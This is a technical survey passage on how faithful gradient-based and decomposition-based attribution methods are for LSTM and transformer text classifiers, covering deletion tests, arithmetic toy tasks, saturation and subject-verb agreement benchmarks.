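Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a special mask symbol. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the mask symbol, which never appeared in the training data. That output will largely reflect arbitrary things such as the random starting weights. The scores therefore only partly describe what the model learned from its data, which is what people expect an explanation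 to describe.

Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removing words matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets, including the two-class version of the movie-review treebank, and removed the same randomly chosen words in five different ways. For BERT on the movie reviews, setting embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol. Because the missing words were identical, the extra loss came from the method of removal. Arras and colleagues also deleted words by setting embeddings to zero in 2016 and 2017, although on different kinds of network.

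Hase and colleagues propose training classifiers on incomplete texts as well as whole ones. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and at least half of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

The extra training also changed the ranking of some explanation methods, although the researchers' own search method remained the best. One test keeps only the most relevant words and measures how much confidence the model loses, so a smaller loss is better. On a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary models lost 11.9 points with Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, and 20.0 with LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly masked texts. After the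 extra training, LIME did better than Anchors, with a loss of 27.1 points compared with 31.0.

Arras and colleagues used ordinarily trained classifiers, so this objection applies to their results. There are some replies:

- Random removal damages sentences too, so measuring from that baseline takes out part of the effect. It does not take out all of it, because losing "not" may disturb a classifier in a different way from losing "of".
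- Arras, Osman and colleagues got similar results when they set the embeddings to zero instead of cutting the words out. This makes it less likely that their ranking depends on one kind of damage, although both kinds produce unnatural input.
- A newer version of the test deletes words only partly. *Noiser* (2025) uses a form of it by Zhao and Aletras, which masks random parts of each word's vector in proportion to its relevance. This takes the size of the scores into account as well as their order, but a partly masked vector is not a real word either.

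Researchers are still revising such tests for current language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the tests can penalise methods unfairly when they remove more information under one method's scores than under another's, and corrects for the expected loss of information.

### Who gets to be 100?

Occlusion scores 100 in the 2019 experiment because the researchers defined the scale that way. They explain that occlusion works almost like the test itself, since it removes each word and ranks the words by how much the probability drops. This gives it a large advantage, and a method whose scores resemble occlusion's will also do well, whether or not it describes the network's reasoning. Ju and colleagues similarly objected in 2021 that these tests mainly measure how similar an explanation method is to the test,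 which is taken as the truth. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) repeats their objection.

Arras, Osman and colleagues point out that nobody tuned LRP or CD to the deletion test. LRP deletes no words, yet it comes close to occlusion with far less computation. Its score of 97 is therefore a real achievement, but it measures only how well LRP predicts the effects of deletion.

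A different test could favour SA. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for a linear model, the best method depends on how the test removes an input. Gradient×Input and occlusion are among the best methods if the test sets inputs to zero, but plain gradient scores are best if it adds random noise. In an experiment with an image classifier, the ranking of more than 15 methods also changed with the type of replacement.

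SA estimates how much the score would change if a word's embedding shifted slightly at random. SA would therefore rank first in a test that made small random shifts to the embeddings, instead of deleting words, and measured the squared change in the score.

The choice between these tests depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who asks why a classifier labeled a review negative usually wants to know how the presence of certain words affected the prediction. Deleting a word is a crude way to measure this, but it is more direct than adding noise to an embedding.

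Some other measures of faithfulness involve neither. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several that are not equivalent, including one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Methods whose scores are designed to add up this way pass automatically, so the check can't show whether they assign relevance to the right inputs.

### Adding and subtracting numbers

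Arras, Osman and colleagues also built two arithmetic tasks in which the correct relevances are known. An LSTM receives a sequence of number pairs and must add two of the numbers in one task, and subtract the later one from the earlier one in the other. Those two numbers each come first in their pair, followed by a zero. Every other pair has a zero first and a random number second as a distraction.

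The network has a single memory cell and 17 parameters. The researchers trained it until they had 50 accurate copies for each task, and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 pairs. A good explanation should assign each of the two numbers a relevance equal to its value, negated if the network subtracts that number, and assign the distractors zero relevance.

They left SA out of the results because it performed poorly. The formula explains why. A network can solve the addition task by adding up the first-place values of all the pairs, since the extra ones are zero. The derivative of this sum is 1 for every first-place value and 0 for every second-place value. A shortened sequence whose correct answer is 0.2 illustrates the result:

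| Input pair | SA | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.7) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −0.9) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0) | 1 | −0.6 |

Sensitivity analysis gives the distractors as much relevance as the numbers, because a number in any distractor's place would have changed the answer. It also can't recover the values 0.8 and −0.6, because the derivative of a sum doesn't depend on the numbers being added.

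In subtraction, the derivative is 1 for the earlier number and −1 for the later one. Squaring makes both 1, so SA scores don't show which number the network subtracted. Keeping the sign would fix that, but the scores still wouldn't reflect the numbers' values. A trained LSTM's derivatives will vary somewhat around 1 and −1, but not in a way that reliably encodes those values.

Among the methods that the researchers did report, Gradient×Input, occlusion, CD and LRP with the signal rule all succeeded on addition. Their relevances had correlations above 99.9% with both numbers. The other three LRP rules failed, with correlations between 1% and 51%. Subtraction was harder, because the network has to remember which number came first:

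| Method | Correlation with earlier number (%) | Correlation with later number (%) | Share of relevance on the two numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Gradient×Input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| CD | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half-and-half rule | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
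| LRP, absolute-value rule | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

The last two rules did no better than spreading the relevance evenly over 13 or 14 pairs, which would put about 15% of it on the two numbers. Both rules conserve relevance, and so does the half-and-half rule. CD's scores for a chosen input and for the rest also add up to the output, but its relevance for the earlier number tended to fall as that number rose. A method can therefore divide up the whole prediction score and still give the shares to the wrong inputs.

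The three LRP rules probably fail because they assign relevance to the gates, which also respond to distractors. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues justify giving the gates no relevance by noting that a gate never quite reaches zero, so only the signal can make the product zero. Arras, Osman and colleagues attribute occlusion's failure to unnatural input again, since the network always received two numbers in training and becomes unreliable when one is missing. They suspect that CD fails because the gates are so close to 0 or 1 that CD's method of splitting them becomes inaccurate.

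The arithmetic and deletion tests rank the methods differently. CD scored 92 when the most relevant words were deleted first but failed at subtraction, while Gradient×Input scored 66 and passed. The arithmetic tasks suit Gradient×Input because the answer is a linear function of the two numbers, whereas the sentiment of a sentence is not a linear function of its words. Arras, Osman and colleagues therefore describe the arithmetic tasks as a necessary but not sufficient test of a trustworthy method.

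### Finding the subject of a verb

The results so far come from a group that includes several of LRP's inventors. Poerner and colleagues did not help invent LRP, but they were proposing a method of their own. They criticised deletion for producing ungrammatical sentences, so their tests leave the sentences intact.

One was the test with mixed documents described earlier. On Yelp reviews, the length of the gradient, which gives the same ranking as SA, had a hit rate of 61% to 70%, while LRP had a hit rate of 84% to 92%.

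The other test used networks that read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", for example, the verb should be singular because its subject is "link". When the prediction was correct, a method scored a hit if it gave the subject the highest relevance.

The table gives the hit rates for this test and for mixed newsgroup posts. GRUs are gated recurrent networks similar to LSTMs, and the "quasi" versions replace part of the recurrence with convolution.

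| Network | Newsgroups: random | Newsgroups: gradient length | Newsgroups: LRP | Subject: random | Subject: gradient length | Subject: LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 20% | 45% | 82% | 27% | 48% | 90% |
| Quasi-GRU | 19% | 47% | 83% | 27% | 23% | 90% |
| LSTM | 22% | 25% | 79% | 27% | 63% | 86% |
| Quasi-LSTM | 22% | 33% | 85% | 27% | 19% | 91% |
| Convolutional | 21% | 79% | 89% | – | – | – |

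How well the gradient's length performs depends heavily on the type of network. It came within 10 points of LRP on the convolutional network but was barely better than chance on the LSTM that sorted the same kind of posts. It scored 63% at finding the subject with an LSTM, less than the 66% scored by always choosing the last word before the verb.

These hit rates rely on an assumption about which words the networks use. In "few if any events in history", "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, but a method that picks it gets no credit. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, but they defend the comparison between methods.

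They also looked at wrong predictions. If a network wrongly predicted a plural verb, for instance, a plural noun elsewhere in the sentence might have caused the error, so a method counted as correct if it gave such a noun the highest relevance. LRP did this in 52% to 63% of cases and the gradient's length in 9% to 19%, while choosing a word at random succeeded in 12% or 13%.

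## When is the gradient itself zero, unstable or arbitrary?

Gradient×Input includes the sign and the input value that sensitivity analysis (SA) leaves out, but it still relies on derivatives taken only at the original sentence. These derivatives may be zero for words that matter, or quite different from those at an almost identical input. They can also reflect a part of the scores that has no effect on the prediction.

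### Two strong words, no gradient

Suppose that two strongly positive words each add 1 to a sum, and that the network caps the sum at 1:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ = x₂ = 1

The sum is 2, so a small change to either word leaves the score at 1. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and SA and Gradient×Input assign zero relevance to both words. Occlusion fails too, because blanking out one word leaves a sum of 1, which keeps the score at 1. But blanking out both words takes the score from 1 to 0, so together they account for the whole score.

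This is called saturation, where the output no longer responds to small changes in inputs that matter. Saturation doesn't require a hard cap. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the output rises by 0.993 as the input goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at 1 is only about 0.034.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the saturation problem in some networks but not others. If a network computes the cap as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU outputs 0 for the two words. The score then comes entirely from the constant 1, and the basic rule assigns all the relevance to this bias. If the network uses tanh(x₁ + x₂) instead, LRP passes the relevance through the tanh unchanged and gives each word half of the score. The LSTM's memory also goes through a tanh, so LRP has an advantage there.

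### Averaging along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat saturation as a violation of a basic requirement. If an input differs from some reference input in only one feature, and the network's outputs for the two differ, that feature must get some relevance. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual input x and averages the derivatives on the way:

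R_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

With a reference of (0, 0), the path for the two words runs through the points (α, α). The sum is 2α, so both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Each derivative averages 0.5 along the path, so each word gets a relevance of 0.5. The relevances always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which here is 1.

| Method | Each word's score with the hard cap | Each word's score with tanh |
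|---|---|---|
| SA | 0 | 0.005 |
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0.07 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.20 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.48 |

In practice, a sum over a limited number of points approximates the average. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. With 20 points, explaining a 20-word sentence takes about 20 times as much computation as SA and about twice as much as occlusion.

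Requiring relevances to add up to the change in the output does not determine how that change is divided among the inputs. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while a method based on Shapley values assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

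### What should the reference be?

Integrated Gradients explains the difference from the reference, so changing the reference can change the explanation completely. If the reference in the capped example is (0.5, 0.5), the sum is already 1 at the start, so the score stays flat along the whole path and both words get zero again.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that carries no signal and has a score near zero. They use a black image for image models and an all-zero embedding for text models. They concede that the zero embedding is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

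What zero means also depends on how the network's inputs are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that produce identical outputs, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients give the same heatmap for both networks, but Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference give different ones.

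The same thing can happen with words. The toy classifier without gates gave "a", "thrilling" and "mess" contributions of 0.1, 2.0 and −2.2. If we add 1 to the first number of every embedding and subtract 6 from the score to compensate, the prediction score is still −0.1, but Gradient×Input now gives the words 2.1, 4.0 and −0.2, so "a" seems to be strong praise. SA still gives each word 5 because it leaves out the input value. This stability is an advantage, although SA doesn't distinguish the three words before or after the change.

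Researchers still use different references for language models:

- *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's text with padding, or with the end-of-text token if the model has no padding token.
- *DeltaTrace* (2026), a related method that also divides up the difference from a reference, uses the end-of-text token.
- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask symbol. Its model learned to fill in masked words during training, so the symbol has a learned meaning of "no information here". The paper points out that models trained to predict the next word have no such symbol, and never learned to read zeros or padding as missing information.

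Findings on how well Integrated Gradients works also conflict. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that, with a zero reference, it gave far too much weight to early words and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia", and concludes that the method performs poorly for large language models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses influential tokens to steer models, found it more reliable than plain gradients. The two results are hard to compare, partly because *Jacobian Scopes* scores a word by the length of its vector of integrated gradients, which discards the sign.

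The path used by Integrated Gradients can also lie entirely in a region where the gradient is zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which has a zero gradient at (0, 0) although large enough inputs would raise the output. The paper also considers it a failure when Integrated Gradients returns zero in such regions. That is fair if the user wants to know what could change the output, but zero seems right if the user wants to know what produced the current output, since the inputs have not yet produced anything.

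### Small changes, large jumps

Montavon and colleagues propose that two nearly equivalent inputs should get nearly equivalent explanations. Their test looks for the pair of inputs with the largest value of

(sum of absolute changes in relevance) / (distance between the inputs)

Their example is f = max(x₁, x₂). At (1.01, 1), only x₁ affects the output, so SA gives the inputs relevances of 1 and 0. At (1, 1.01), it gives them 0 and 1. The output is 1.01 both times, but the relevances change by a total of 2 over a distance of about 0.014, a ratio of about 141. The ratio grows without limit as the two points get closer. Gradient×Input jumps in the same way. So does Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, because x₁ is the larger input along the whole path to (1.01, 1).

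LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which assigns relevance only to positive contributions, passes this test. It gives the inputs 0.51 and 0.50 at the first point and 0.50 and 0.51 at the second, for a ratio of about 1.4. The basic LRP rule equals Gradient×Input in this network, so it has the same jump.

Montavon and colleagues also moved a handwritten "2" across an image and tracked the relevance in each quarter. The network's output varied little, but the relevance scores from SA and Gradient×Input fluctuated strongly, while those from the smoother LRP rule did not. This is a single illustration by developers of LRP. An LSTM's tanh and sigmoid functions have no corners, so its gradients cannot jump, though they can still change steeply. The gradients of the newsgroup classifier described earlier are more prone to jumps, because it keeps only each filter's strongest response.

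Deep ReLU networks have more corners than shallow ones. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took networks with a single input number, 200 ReLUs per layer and random starting weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

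The derivative of such a network is a sum over the paths from input to output that pass only through active neurons. In this analysis, a typical input activates half the neurons in each layer, and two typical inputs both activate the same quarter. Each extra layer therefore halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, slow this decline to roughly 1/√L if the network also normalises its layers.

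Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why deep networks are hard to train, and their analysis covers only untrained networks. They expect training to reduce the problem, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) showed in *SmoothGrad*, using an image classifier, that trained networks still have it to some degree. They changed a picture too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier still got it right, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably.

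### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues propose, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

smoothed gradient = (1/n) × Σ ∇f_c(x + noise)

Suppose we average the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) over noisy copies of the point (1.01, 1), with noise of typical size 0.1 on each input. In about 53% of the copies, x₁ is the larger input, so the averaged derivatives are about 0.53 and 0.47. At (1, 1.01) they are about 0.47 and 0.53. Each derivative therefore changes by only about 0.06 between the two points, compared with 1 without averaging.

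The method does little to fix saturation, though. In the capped example, both derivatives stay zero unless the noise lowers the sum from 2 to below 1. With noise of typical size 0.2 on each word, this happens about twice in 10,000 samples.

Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest heatmaps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. Using 50 samples takes 50 times as much computation as SA. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, on 200 random images, because they had no correct explanations to compare with. A cleaner heatmap is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, since, as they acknowledge, the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision.

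*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it remains uncertain whether such noise reflects what the model learned or a limitation of the method. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues note that ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels. They find that smoothing the explanation by substituting a simpler model makes it less faithful.

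*AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that some of the noisy samples fall outside the range of valid pixel values, which adds new noise to the heatmap. Invalid samples are harder to avoid with text, where noisy embeddings almost never match real words. The results can also change drastically with the noise level, according to the review of earlier work in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026).

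*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* leaves SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients out of its comparison because each needs settings that a user cannot tune without knowing the right explanation, and each takes many extra passes through the network.

### A change that the probabilities don't register

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to explaining a single class's score. Add the same function g(x) to the score of every class. The first line below gives the new probability, and the second gives the new gradient:

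exp(f_c + g) / Σ_k exp(f_k + g) = exp(g) exp(f_c) / (exp(g) Σ_k exp(f_k)) = P_c

∇(f_c + g) = ∇f_c + ∇g

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities and the predicted class stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each score changes by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

Decompositions have the same problem, because they divide up a score that now includes g. Suppose the toy classifier, in its original encoding, has a score for "negative" that is the opposite of its score for "positive". Adding 10 times the first number of the first word, "a", to both scores raises the score for "positive" from −0.1 to 0.9 and the score for "negative" from 0.1 to 1.1, so "positive" still has a probability of about 45%.

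| Word | SA before | SA after | LRP before | LRP after | LRP for "positive" minus "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 145 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| thrilling | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| mess | 5 | 5 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −4.4 |

LRP's relevances still add up to the score after the change, but 1.0 of the total has nothing to do with the choice between the classes. The change affects occlusion if occlusion measures the drop in the score, but not if it measures the drop in the probability.

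The last column shows a remedy, which is to explain the difference between two scores. The shared function cancels:

(f_a + g) − (f_b + g) = f_a − f_b = ln(P_a / P_b)

The difference depends only on the probabilities, so it stays the same under any change that doesn't change the probabilities. It doesn't fix SA's other faults, though, since all three words still tie at 20.

The user has to choose the second class. For a movie review, the difference between the scores for "positive" and "very positive" mostly concerns the strength of the praise, while the difference between "positive" and "negative" concerns the sentiment itself. In other tasks the choice is obvious. For example, *A Close Look* tests whether language models match a verb to its subject, and explains the difference between the scores of the singular and plural verb forms.

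Explaining the probability also removes g, but it brings back saturation. When the classifier is almost certain, all the derivatives of the probability are close to zero.

### Does this happen in ordinary networks?

Nobody adds such a function to a classifier by accident, but training with the usual loss doesn't prevent one, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The movie-review LSTM would have one if the five sets of weights in its final layer had a component in common. We can't tell from this argument how large that component is in the trained classifier.

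*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) deliberately produces the effect by altering an image classifier, VGG19, without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps for the pre-softmax scores then highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps for the probabilities stay the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradients often look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that the class scores also contain an implicit model of what typical inputs for each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. To test the idea, they trained one image classifier to improve the implicit model and another to make it worse. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant, which should leave accuracy high if the ranking is good. Accuracy held up best for the improved network and worst for the worsened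 one, with an ordinary network in between. The improved network's gradients were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels the ordinary network could do without.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that it is best not to explain classifiers with gradients of single scores. They also recommend that deletion tests measure changes in accuracy or probability, not in scores. The movie-review tests described earlier measured accuracy, so a shared function could distort a method's ranking of the words but not the measured effect of deleting them.

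A score difference cancels only functions that all the classes share. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapid wave, ε × sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10. The same wave added to only one class's score would remain in the difference. Heo and colleagues (2019) and Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that people can also deliberately train a model to have misleading gradients while keeping its predictions practically the same.

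## Does the failure persist in transformer language models?

The deletion and arithmetic tests used LSTMs and convolutional networks from before 2020. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the words of a text in parallel instead of carrying a memory from one word to the next. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each. A stack of layers then updates the embeddings, and the model outputs a score for each token that could come next or fill a blank.

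### What attention and normalisation change

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. To update token j, the layer computes a matching score between j and each token i that j has access to. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer then computes

new content for j = Σ_i weight_ij × value_i

where value_i is a list of numbers computed from token i. The weight acts like a gate in an LSTM, and the value like the signal.

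Layer normalisation keeps a list of numbers in a stable range by subtracting the list's mean from each number and dividing the result by the list's standard deviation.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that both steps can stop Gradient×Input from adding up to the prediction score. In attention, the total changes by an amount that depends on how the matching scores vary together with the tokens' own numbers. The layer computes the scores from those numbers, so this amount is unlikely to be zero. In normalisation, nearly everything cancels:

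relevance passed down = (1 − V / (V + ε)) × relevance received

V is the variance of the list, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If V is much larger than ε, the factor in brackets is almost zero.

The list 1, 2, 6 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.16, so normalisation turns the 6 into (6 − 3) / 2.16 = 1.39. In this example, that value is the prediction score.

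| Input | Derivative | Sensitivity analysis (SA) | Gradient×Input | Gradient×Input, standard deviation held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.0019 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.055 | 0.0030 | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.07 | 1.85 |
| Total | – | 0.0051 | 0 | 1.39 |

Raising the 6 also raises the standard deviation that divides it, so the score barely changes. SA therefore gives the lowest relevance to the largest input, even though that input makes the score high. The Gradient×Input scores add up to zero because doubling all three inputs would not change the output.

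### Three ways to decompose the score

Ali and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. This makes both steps linear, so the basic LRP rule applies. Holding the attention weights constant has the same effect as the LSTM rule that gives all the relevance to the signal. In the example, holding the standard deviation constant gives the values in the last column, which add up to the score.

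Ali and colleagues tested this on seven text datasets and two others. For the texts, they started with a sentence of "unknown word" tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and tracked the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, the two-class version of the movie-review treebank, the area under this probability curve was 0.664 for a random order and 0.847 for Gradient×Input. Fixing only attention raised it to 0.855, fixing only normalisation to 0.907, and fixing both to 0.908, so the normalisation fix accounted for nearly all the gain. The version with both fixes also came first on the other eight datasets, but the comparison did not include SA or any other plain gradient score.

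*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also propagates relevance through the attention weights. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half of the product's relevance. The weight's half is then propagated back through the softmax to the tokens that produced the attention scores. The softmax step uses Gradient×Input, which does not conserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than alternative methods on several models, including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7b.

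The third method, ALTI-Logit, relies on each transformer layer adding its output to a running total, so the final prediction score is a sum of contributions from the layers. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, divide each attention layer's contribution among the token positions, again with constant weights.

By the middle of the network, though, each position holds a mixture of several words. ALTI-Logit estimates the mixture and divides each position's contribution among those words accordingly. In an example by Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the score for the next word. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The method does not trace the contributions of the feed-forward layers, the transformer's other main component,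 back to individual words.

### Finding the subject in real sentences

Leila Arras, first author of the LSTM comparisons, and four colleagues tested all three decompositions in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (February 2025). Like Poerner and colleagues, they used subject-verb agreement.

The sentences come from Wikipedia. Each has one to four nouns between the subject and the verb, all differing from the subject in number. A model that relied on the nearest noun would therefore choose the wrong verb form, such as "is" instead of "are" after "the keys to the old cabinet". The six models chose the right form 92% to 97% of the time, so it is reasonable to assume that they usually relied on the subject.

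The test had four steps:

1. Give the model the sentence. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 received only the words before the verb, while BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked.
2. Keep the sentence if the model gives the correct verb form a higher score than the other form.
3. Explain the difference between the two scores.
4. Check whether the subject is among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

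Each model had about 28,500 sentences before the second step. "Gradient size" in the table is either SA's sum of squared derivatives or the sum of their absolute values, whichever performed better, so the figures may overstate SA's performance.

| Model | Random | Gradient size | Gradient×Input | LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 8% | 78% | 29% | 69% | 78% | – |
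| BERT-large | 8% | 56% | 21% | 56% | 64% | – |
| GPT-2 small | 28% | 59% | 26% | 74% | 71% | 87% |
| GPT-2 XL | 28% | 58% | 32% | 82% | 78% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24% | 28% | 37% | 69% | 88% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24% | 28% | 38% | 75% | 89% | 61% |

The plain gradient tied with the best decomposition on BERT-base, but it was barely better than choosing at random on the two Llama models, the newest of the six. The results were similar on a second measure, based on how high the subject ranked. The gradient scored slightly above AttnLRP on BERT-base and slightly below random on the larger Llama model.

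Model size does not explain the decline. The gradient did worse on the larger BERT, but about equally well on the two GPT-2 models and equally badly on the two Llama models. The researchers could not explain why the results differed so much between model families.

Gradient×Input beat SA in the LSTM tests, but it did worse than the plain gradient on both BERT and GPT-2, and was close to random on GPT-2. Adding the sign and the input value is therefore not a reliable fix for transformers. *A Close Look* helps locate the problem by proving that LRP for these models is Gradient×Input with three quantities held constant: the attention weights, the standard deviation in normalisation, and the ratio of output to input in each activation function. These changes alone raised the hit rate from 29% to 69% on BERT-base and from 26% to 74% on GPT-2 small.

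AttnLRP's success on Llama is more surprising, because it splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. On LSTMs, that rule did no better than random deletion and failed the arithmetic tasks. The results may differ because finding the subject depends heavily on the attention weights, and LRP assigns them no relevance when it treats them as constants. But LRP beat AttnLRP on GPT-2, so this can't be the whole explanation.

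None of the three decompositions was best in every case. The subject could rank high without receiving most of the relevance, and even the best result put only 41% of the positive relevance on it. ALTI-Logit's heatmaps for Llama also showed a lot of relevance on the marker that opens every text.

The researchers also judged the methods by sign alone, expecting positive relevance for the subject and zero or negative relevance for every other token. Random scores were right half the time, and most methods did worse. Gradient×Input did best, at 50% to 61%. The researchers concluded that the expectation was wrong, because other words may reasonably support the verb form too.

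The test by Poerner and colleagues has the same weakness, because it treats the subject as the only correct answer. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of test sentences because words such as "many" could also show that the verb should be plural. Automatic labels can also be wrong. According to *A Close Look*, Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to another verb. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's average score on GPT-2 small, based on the subject's rank, was 0.81 instead of about 0.60. The new labels come from parsing software, which also makes mistakes, but these should affect all the methods.

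Two of the five researchers, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, had helped develop AttnLRP, but a method from another group performed best on GPT-2.

### Short reviews, and a test against random words

Subject-verb agreement tests grammar, but SA's poor reputation comes from sentiment tasks. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared gradient scores with attention scores on sentiment, using seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The attention scores average the attention weights over all layers. The paper doesn't give a formula for its gradient scores, so they may not rank the tokens as SA would.

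The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest relevance, removes the rest and measures how much of the model's confidence survives:

share kept = (confidence with the chosen tokens − confidence with no text) / (confidence with the full text − confidence with no text)

For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", suppose the model's confidence in "positive" is 0.78 with the full text, 0.50 with no text and 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full text raises confidence by 0.28 and the two words raise it by 0.22, so the share kept is 0.22 / 0.28, or about 79%. The test then repeats this calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the chosen words keep a larger share than 46 of those sets, the win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%.

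The table gives the average win rates on short movie-review sentences (SST-2) and on news items that the models sort into four topics (AG News).

| Model | SST-2: attention | SST-2: gradient | AG News: attention | AG News: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 60.6% | 56.0% | 70.8% | 48.7% |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2% | 42.4% | 56.0% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 46.0% | 47.5% | 42.2% |
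| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4% | 55.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2% | 40.5% | 49.4% | 39.1% |

On the movie reviews, the gradient scores did worse than random words in five of the seven models and only slightly better in the other two. A win rate such as 47.4% may not differ reliably from 50%, since the paper reports an uncertainty of about five points either way for a comparable rate. But attention did better than the gradient in all seven models.

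Basu and Chakraborty also show four sentences in which the gradient explanation for Llama 3.1 did worse than every random set. In three of them, including one with "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the explanation included "a" but not the adjectives. They chose these examples to illustrate the failure, so the examples do not show how common it is.

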